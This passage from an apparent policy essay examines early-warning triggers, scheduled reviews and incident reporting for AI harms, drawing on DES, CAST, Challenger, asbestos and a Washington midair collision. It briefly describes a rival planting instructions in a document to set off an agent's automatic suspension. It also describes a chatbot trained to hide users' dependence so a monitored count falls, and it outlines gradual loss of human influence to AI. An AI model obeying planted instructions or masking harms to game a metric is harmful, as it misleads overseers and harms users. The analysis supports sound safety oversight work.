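About a third of the 88 were real risks. In roughly another third, the evidence was still unsettled.

These results are good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. They don't show that 4 in 88 precautionary decisions are mistaken, because the sample consists of cases that critics chose to complain about. Hansen and Tickner also count a case as a false alarm only if scientists have at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33.

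Their definition also requires a regulator to have acted, so it excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, in which health agencies kept recommending the vaccine but many British parents refused it. Anyone designing a public warning would have to count that scare as a harmful false alarm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their categories involve judgement, but their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is stronger than the evidence supports.

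The swine flu programme shows how expensive a mistake can be. The federal government spent more than $100 million on it and paid another $83 million in compensation after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer. Officials thought distributing it at that point would take too long, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

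### Triggers on exposure

In 1955, manufacturers could count the DES pills they sold, years before anyone could count the resulting cancers. One major American manufacturer's sales closely matched the number of cancers 20 years later. An exposure trigger uses this kind of information to start a response when a certain number of people have used a product, or have used it heavily or at a vulnerable age.

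One way to set the level is to combine the worst plausible risk with the largest acceptable harm. Suppose a company has followed n early users for the full latency period without finding a case. By the rule of three, the risk is at most about 3/n. If the company will accept no more than H people harmed, the largest number of users it can justify is

N = H × n/3

With 3,000 people followed and a limit of 100 cases, the company could justify 100,000 users. Following 30,000 people would justify a million.

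Applied strictly, this formula would keep a product small for ten years if its suspected harm took ten years to appear, which would be hard to defend for a useful product. The formula also works only for harms that are very rare without the product. Loneliness, for example, is common among people who have never used a chatbot, so researchers would need a comparison group.

It's therefore usually better for an exposure trigger to start a study than to stop sales. A chatbot company might agree that once 100,000 people under 18 use its product for more than two hours a day, it will pay independent researchers to follow several thousand of them. The company should record age and hours of use from the start, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably ten years later, but it doesn't need to keep the conversations.

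Measures of intensity can also be wrong. Asbestosis usually took ten or more years of exposure, but a few months could be enough to cause mesothelioma. A trigger designed around long-serving workers would have missed mesothelioma.

### How an early sign can mislead

An intermediate sign is a leading indicator that appears between exposure and harm. For example, doctors use high blood pressure as a sign of a future stroke. A good intermediate sign can save years of waiting, but people may then treat the sign without reducing the harm.

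The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which may turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. It seemed reasonable to expect drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

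Only a comparison of deaths revealed the danger. Non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so counting milder problems would not have revealed it.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns that doctors have since applied the CAST result to many kinds of heart patient the trial didn't include. Extra beats were still useful as an intermediate sign after CAST because they could help doctors identify patients at risk, but a fall in extra beats didn't prove that a treatment worked. Similarly, a company can use an early sign to trigger a response, but it needs a different measure to judge whether the response has succeeded.

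Suppose a chatbot company counts messages in which users say they can't cope without the chatbot. When the count passes a threshold, the company trains the chatbot to change the subject whenever users say this. The count falls, but users may be just as dependent as before and have learned not to mention it. To find out, the company would have to measure something its training didn't target, such as how much time users spend with other people.

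### Reviews that use must pass before it can grow

Under a scheduled review, permission to expand lapses unless someone produces new evidence. France's 1997 asbestos ban handled exemptions this way. A product could stay in use only if no effective and safer substitute existed, and officials reviewed each exemption every year.

A review should also ask whether the product still brings the benefit that justified it, a question that would have been enough in the case of DES. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into decisions from the start, so that officials can relax a mistaken restriction as well as tighten a weak one.

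For a fast-growing product, tying reviews to use makes more sense than tying them to the calendar. If the number of users quadruples in a year, a review at each doubling would give two reviews instead of one. The reviewers should also decide how far evidence about an old model applies to a new one, since otherwise a company could set aside the earlier evidence and start over with every release.

### Loss of skills

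People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing it themselves. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a 2025 study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

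The obvious indicator is performance on a regular test without the AI. A hospital could compare each doctor's results with their earlier ones, and require more unaided practice if the results fall by an agreed amount. The document company could plant an error in a few tax summaries, with its customers' consent, and check whether the customers' bookkeepers still notice.

Such tests can't detect a decline in people who never learned the skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms and workers will invest less in training for tasks they expect AI to take over, even before it does. The number of trainees could therefore fall years before average skill does. But losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. The tests should therefore focus on situations where the AI is likely to fail or be unavailable.

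### Emotional dependence

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, but the estimate doesn't show what happens to those people later. In a 2025 trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Four weeks is also far too short to reveal a harm that develops over years.

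A company could track daily hours by age group and ask a random sample of users about their contact with friends and family. If heavy use among teenagers passed a set level, the company could offer a randomly chosen group of them a daily limit and compare that group with the rest after six months. This would give much better evidence of cause. The comparison should include everyone who was offered the limit, because people who accepted it might differ from those who refused.

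### The erosion of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower and much larger harm. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work and thought. Workers can strike, consumers can choose what to buy, and governments rely on taxes from people's wages. If AI replaced most human labour, people would lose much of this leverage, even if no AI system sought power. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics, which would make the change harder to resist.

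The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises it as a loss of resilience that continues until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

So far both accounts rest mainly on argument. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of the economy. These figures provide a baseline but don't show that the decline has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the decline might stop well short of catastrophe.

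Labour's share of income is a natural indicator, although it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Consumer spending is riskier to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on government payments while AI systems make more and more economic decisions. Those payments would keep consumer spending up without restoring people's influence, much as the drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats without preventing deaths. It would help to track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the share of hiring and investment decisions that AI makes without a person reviewing them.

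Kasirzadeh's account requires a measure of resilience. A government could switch off the AI in one tax office or hospital department for a day each year, with safeguards, and record how well the staff managed. If the staff took longer each year to restore normal service, the government could require them to keep a manual alternative.

| Claimed harm | Exposure to count | Early sign | Possible first response |
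|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Share of tasks done with AI | Worse results in unaided tests, fewer trainees | More practice without AI |
| Emotional dependence | Hours of use a day, by age | Less contact with other people | A randomised trial of daily limits |
| Loss of human influence | Share of important decisions AI makes without review | Falling share of income and tax revenue from wages, slower recovery in drills | A public inquiry with power to require human review |

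It is also hard to decide who should respond to the last of these harms. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, so a single company can't do much. A government could act for everyone, but if most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits, it would have less reason to protect its citizens' influence. This is a reason to decide early who must respond, while the government still depends on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, so a trigger might at first lead only to an inquiry.

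### The case against acting early

Withholding a useful product also harms people. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet opposed a complete ban on asbestos, arguing that asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". The journal badly underestimated the deaths, but it was right that fireproofing saved lives. An AI system that helps doctors find cancers may likewise do more good this year than it does harm over the next ten by eroding doctors' skills.

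The European Environment Agency says that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short term, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. This helps explain why officials put off prevention, but a product's benefits can be just as hard to see. For example, a patient never learns that a delayed tool would have found their cancer.

The historical evidence is also selective. The Agency's collection includes asbestos and DES because they ended badly, and nobody has counted the products that prompted similar early warnings and proved harmless. The AI evidence is even weaker, since a four-week trial and a before-and-after comparison can't establish what will happen in ten years. The cost-loss rule can still justify a cheap study, because it requires a much lower probability of harm for a cheap study than for a ban.

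Early restrictions may also continue indefinitely, because if a harm could take 40 years to appear, a cautious official can always ask for another decade of data. Regulators can limit this by deciding at the start what evidence would end a restriction, such as a study of a specified size that finds no more than a specified increase in risk.

They also have to decide what happens if the evidence is still unclear on the review date. They can sensibly base that choice on the product's benefit, which is usually quicker to measure than its harm. If good trials show that the product helps people, the restriction should lapse unless the regulator can give new reasons to keep it. If the makers have had several years to show a benefit and haven't done so, as with DES in 1953, permission to use the product should lapse.

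## Why do warnings go unheeded after a threshold is crossed?

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Michigan Public (2025) reported that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The chief accident investigator told FlightGlobal that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, "could have used" these data at any time.

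In one case, the FAA received warnings but nobody there acted on them in time. In other cases a warning fails earlier, because staff don't report the event, or because someone explains it away or raises the threshold.

### Why people don't report

The engineer who set the wrong permission at the document company is probably the first person to notice the mistake, and she has the most to lose by reporting it. Companies that report incidents similarly risk being sued. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, finds that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey it cites, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

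In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that AI companies are best placed to explain their systems' failures but the most reluctant to write the explanations down, because an honest account of a harm is useful evidence for anyone suing over it. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might well fix the company's own product, but it wouldn't alert other companies whose products have the same flaw.

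In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. (OpenAI has since published one.)

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

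The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but had received no reports after six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The airline pilots' union objected to the FAA receiving the reports because it could punish the pilots who sent them. In April 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme. It received 1,464 reports in the first quarter and sent out 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The change of recipient probably explains much of the difference, but the strong promises of immunity that the FAA's deputy administrator had insisted on may also have helped.

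FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. NASA removes every identifying detail and returns the slip with the reporter's name without keeping a copy. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person:

- broke the rule by accident
- didn't commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
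- has no other violation on record from the previous five years
- sent NASA a report within ten days

The last condition gives a pilot who fears being caught a reason to report quickly. Immunity isn't the only motive, though, because AOPA says about 42 per cent of reports don't involve a violation.

NASA has now received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and it can't calculate how often one occurs because, according to NASA's *ASRS*, voluntary reports aren't a representative sample. If reports of a confusing runway sign double, the sign may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have heard that NASA is interested in it. The system is good at finding hazards that nobody had thought to count, but a company that wants a threshold based on a rate would need another source, such as its own logs.

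### Would the same system work for AI?

Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher, has proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. Earlier copies of the aviation system have had mixed results, so having a neutral body receive the reports is not enough. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

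Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. Airline unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. Competition also makes AI developers reluctant to share the technical details others would need in order to learn from a failure. Pilots may also have a motive that AI engineers mostly lack, since a pilot who reports a hazard may have to fly past it again.

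Their study compares nine American industries on seven features, including who reports, to whom, under what obligation and what happens afterwards. Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, and voluntary channels cover the rest. Several channels together can catch most events. The longer version of the study cites an estimate that the FAA learns of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft through one main system and at least ten others.

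Compulsory rules need careful wording. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Wei and Heim didn't weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, so their study is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

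The document company could adopt the immunity rule on a small scale. It would not discipline an engineer for an honest mistake if she reported it within a day, but it would discipline her for hiding it.

### How a target hides incidents

Suppose the document company has 200 precursors a year and its engineers report 90 per cent of them, or 180. It then offers a manager a bonus for cutting the number by a fifth. The next year there are 240 precursors, but the engineers report only 60 per cent:

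240 × 0.6 = 144

Suppose a manager is promised a bonus for cutting reported incidents by a fifth. If reports fall from 180 to 144, the manager gets the bonus, even if the true number of incidents has risen by a fifth. This can happen without anyone lying, because an engineer can call a borderline case a software bug or count fifty refused requests as one attempt.

Regulators face a similar temptation. Wei and Heim note that an agency may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on it.

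The company can estimate how much it is missing by planting test events. If staff report 12 of 20 planted precursors, the reporting rate is about 60 per cent, and 144/0.6 gives the true figure of 240. With only 20 tests the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be from about 180 to 400, but the company would still have reason not to celebrate. It would be safer to base the bonus on how quickly the team investigates reports. If the planted events count too, engineers can't improve that measure by staying silent about hard cases.

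### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how engineers saw damage to these rings for years and came to accept it.

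The space shuttle's original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings in its booster joints. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested how much erosion a ring could survive, found a comfortable margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers raised the amount they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers weren't reckless and mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one, but together they moved the standard far from no damage.

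NASA had something like a tripwire before the Challenger accident. In 1985, after gas had burned through one O-ring in a booster and reached its backup, the manager of the booster project put a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last launch, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

The night before that launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They had seen bad damage after the coldest earlier launch but also some after a warm one, so the link with temperature looked weak. The commission later included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage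 is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300

Vaughan studied one disaster, and shuttles flew with many other known faults that never killed anyone. A project that stopped for every deviation would never launch. But the pattern recurred with falling foam, which struck shuttles for years before it destroyed Columbia in 2003.

Something similar may have happened before the midair collision in Washington. Controllers there often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that because this practice "has repeatedly worked as expected", a busy controller finds it harder to notice when it is failing. The controllers' automatic alarm had also become much less effective as a warning, since an estimated 81 to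 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance. It was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half-hour before the crash.

Gizmodo reported that officials reviewed the near-collisions case by case. Any single one could look like proof that the pilots had managed. But by the rule of three, 85 very close passes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 1 in 28 per pass. Older records might lower that limit, but only if traffic had stayed similar.

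### Experiments on near misses

The researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in experiments they began publishing in 2008. In one, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

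In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a likely sandstorm. They all learned that a severe storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

Participants who doubted the 40 per cent figure could reasonably lower it somewhat. But a rover with that risk would survive three storms in a row about one time in five (0.6<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.22), so a few escapes are weak evidence that the risk is lower. The participants had nothing real at stake, and a professional safety team might do better, although NASA staff took part in some of the studies.

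Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how close it came to causing harm. The document company's log could therefore record the chance of a wide leak next to each event, because "Access controls failed, 1 in 10,000 chance of a wide leak" is harder to dismiss than "no data lost".

### When is it right to move a threshold?

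An airline that allows a steeper descent at London City Airport has good evidence for the change, because the approach there is steeper. The booster manager's waivers had much weaker support, because they relied heavily on the rings having held so far. A change to a trigger is justified mainly by evidence about the link between the trigger and the harm, since the absence of harm so far is usually weak evidence.

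Suppose the document company's alarm has gone off five times and investigators found no danger each time. Even if 45 per cent of alarms were dangerous, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of five harmless alarms in a row, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05. Five harmless alarms therefore can't justify ignoring the sixth. Investigators would have much better evidence if they had traced all five to the same harmless bug and confirmed that the alarm stopped when they fixed it.

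A company that raises a threshold because responding costs too much is accepting more danger, and it shouldn't claim to have found that the danger was lower than it thought.

Companies under pressure find it easy to confuse these reasons, so they need a procedure for changing a threshold:

- **Written reasons.** The person proposing the change records what investigators learned about the trigger, and what finding would reverse the change.
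- **Outside sign-off.** Someone who doesn't gain from the change approves it after seeing the raw data.
- **A delay.** The new level takes effect after, say, 30 days, and never applies to the alarm that prompted it.

The delay matters most because it removes the temptation to resolve a current warning by changing the threshold. Google DeepMind's clause on updating an alert threshold after an alert has no such delay. The launch waivers had none either, since each one applied to the next flight.

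Sign-off can easily become a formality. NASA had several levels of review before each launch, but the commission found that nothing required all of them to consider the constraints and waivers.

The procedure may also let a faulty alarm keep interrupting people for a month. The company can mute it for a day at a time while the change is pending, provided that someone checks the underlying events by hand. The company can tighten a threshold without waiting. But if tightening is always easier than loosening, thresholds will tend to get stricter until nobody can keep up with the alarms, so the company should also review all thresholds on a fixed date.

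### Who has to act?

FAA rules required the agency to review helicopter routes every year, but Homendy reports that it could produce no evidence of such reviews at Washington. The agency also didn't act on concerns from local controllers, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The written requirement was not enough when nobody noticed that the reviews weren't happening.

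The airliner's collision-warning equipment gives two kinds of alert, and only the stronger one obliges pilots to act. About 20 seconds before the collision, the crew heard "Traffic, traffic", an alert they were trained not to manoeuvre on alone. The stronger alert tells pilots to climb or descend, and they must respond at once, even against a controller's instructions. Homendy thinks the crew would probably have obeyed that alert and might have avoided the helicopter. But the system suppresses it below 900 feet during descent, partly because it would often go off in normal flights near the ground. An automatic response needs a low false-alarm rate, since designers will switch off one that interrupts people too often.

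An attacker could also deliberately set off an automatic response to AI incidents. If the document company's software suspended the agent for everyone after 20 refused requests, a rival could take the service offline by planting instructions in one document. Suspending only the affected account would limit the damage.

A named person can use judgement, but needs the authority to act alone. After the collision, the controllers should have taken an alcohol test within two hours if possible. The FAA left the decision whether to test to a management conference that could take place up to three hours after the first notification. Managers decided almost three and a half hours after the collision, when the controllers had gone home, and nobody ever tested them for alcohol. The NTSB recommends that an on-site supervisor decide without waiting for approval. Under existing guidance for airlines, supervisors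 may consult others, but "the supervisor is the person who has to make the decision".

Whoever decides to stop work after a warning carries the blame if the alarm is false, which is a strong reason to hesitate. It helps to make stopping the default. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, which they couldn't do with the data they had. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff instead have to show that an alert is false to keep the work going.

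An outside authority has less reason to protect a product, but it is slower and depends on the company for data. It may also lack power. The NTSB, for example, can only make recommendations. It had urged the FAA to require some passenger flights to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions, and the FAA declined in November 2024. After the collision, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route.

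| Who decides | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Harm that spreads within minutes, where stopping is easy to undo | Every false alarm has its full effect |
| A named person on duty | Evidence that needs judgement within an hour or so | Pressure and blame fall on one person |
| An outside authority | Long suspensions, restarts and changes to thresholds | Delay, and dependence on the company's data |

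### Binding rules, discretion and competition

Competition can raise a company's threshold without anyone deciding to take more risk. In the earlier cost-loss example, withdrawing the file tool was worthwhile above a probability of 0.5 per cent. If customers leave for rivals during the withdrawal and its cost rises from $2 million to $10 million, the level rises to 2.5 per cent. If the developer would also bear only $100 million of the $500 million loss, because the rest falls on other people, and withdrawal still averts 80 per cent of it, the developer's own interest gives

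$10 million/(0.8 × $100 million) = 12.5%

The developer would then wait until the danger was 25 times as high as in the original example.

If a rule binds every competitor, a company that heeds a warning is less likely to lose customers to a less careful one. Liability gives developers another reason to heed warnings by making them pay for more of the harm. But it also discourages companies from writing down their near misses, as McGregor explains. Aviation's compromise seems sensible here. It protects prompt reports of honest mistakes but excludes accidents and crimes.

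The case for discretion is that nobody can foresee every incident, and a rigid rule may stop valuable work for no benefit. A company facing a burdensome, binding commitment may also set the threshold so high that it never applies, or abandon the commitment later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But discretion has a poor record under pressure. The people who waived the launch constraint and those who let OpenAI's tests continue in June 2026 were all free to stop.

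Binding rules are best suited to short, reversible responses, because a company loses little by them even when its rivals carry on. The document company could commit to suspending an account's agent for four hours after any unauthorised access, with no exceptions. The agent would stay off after that unless the head of security had given written reasons for restarting it within the four hours.
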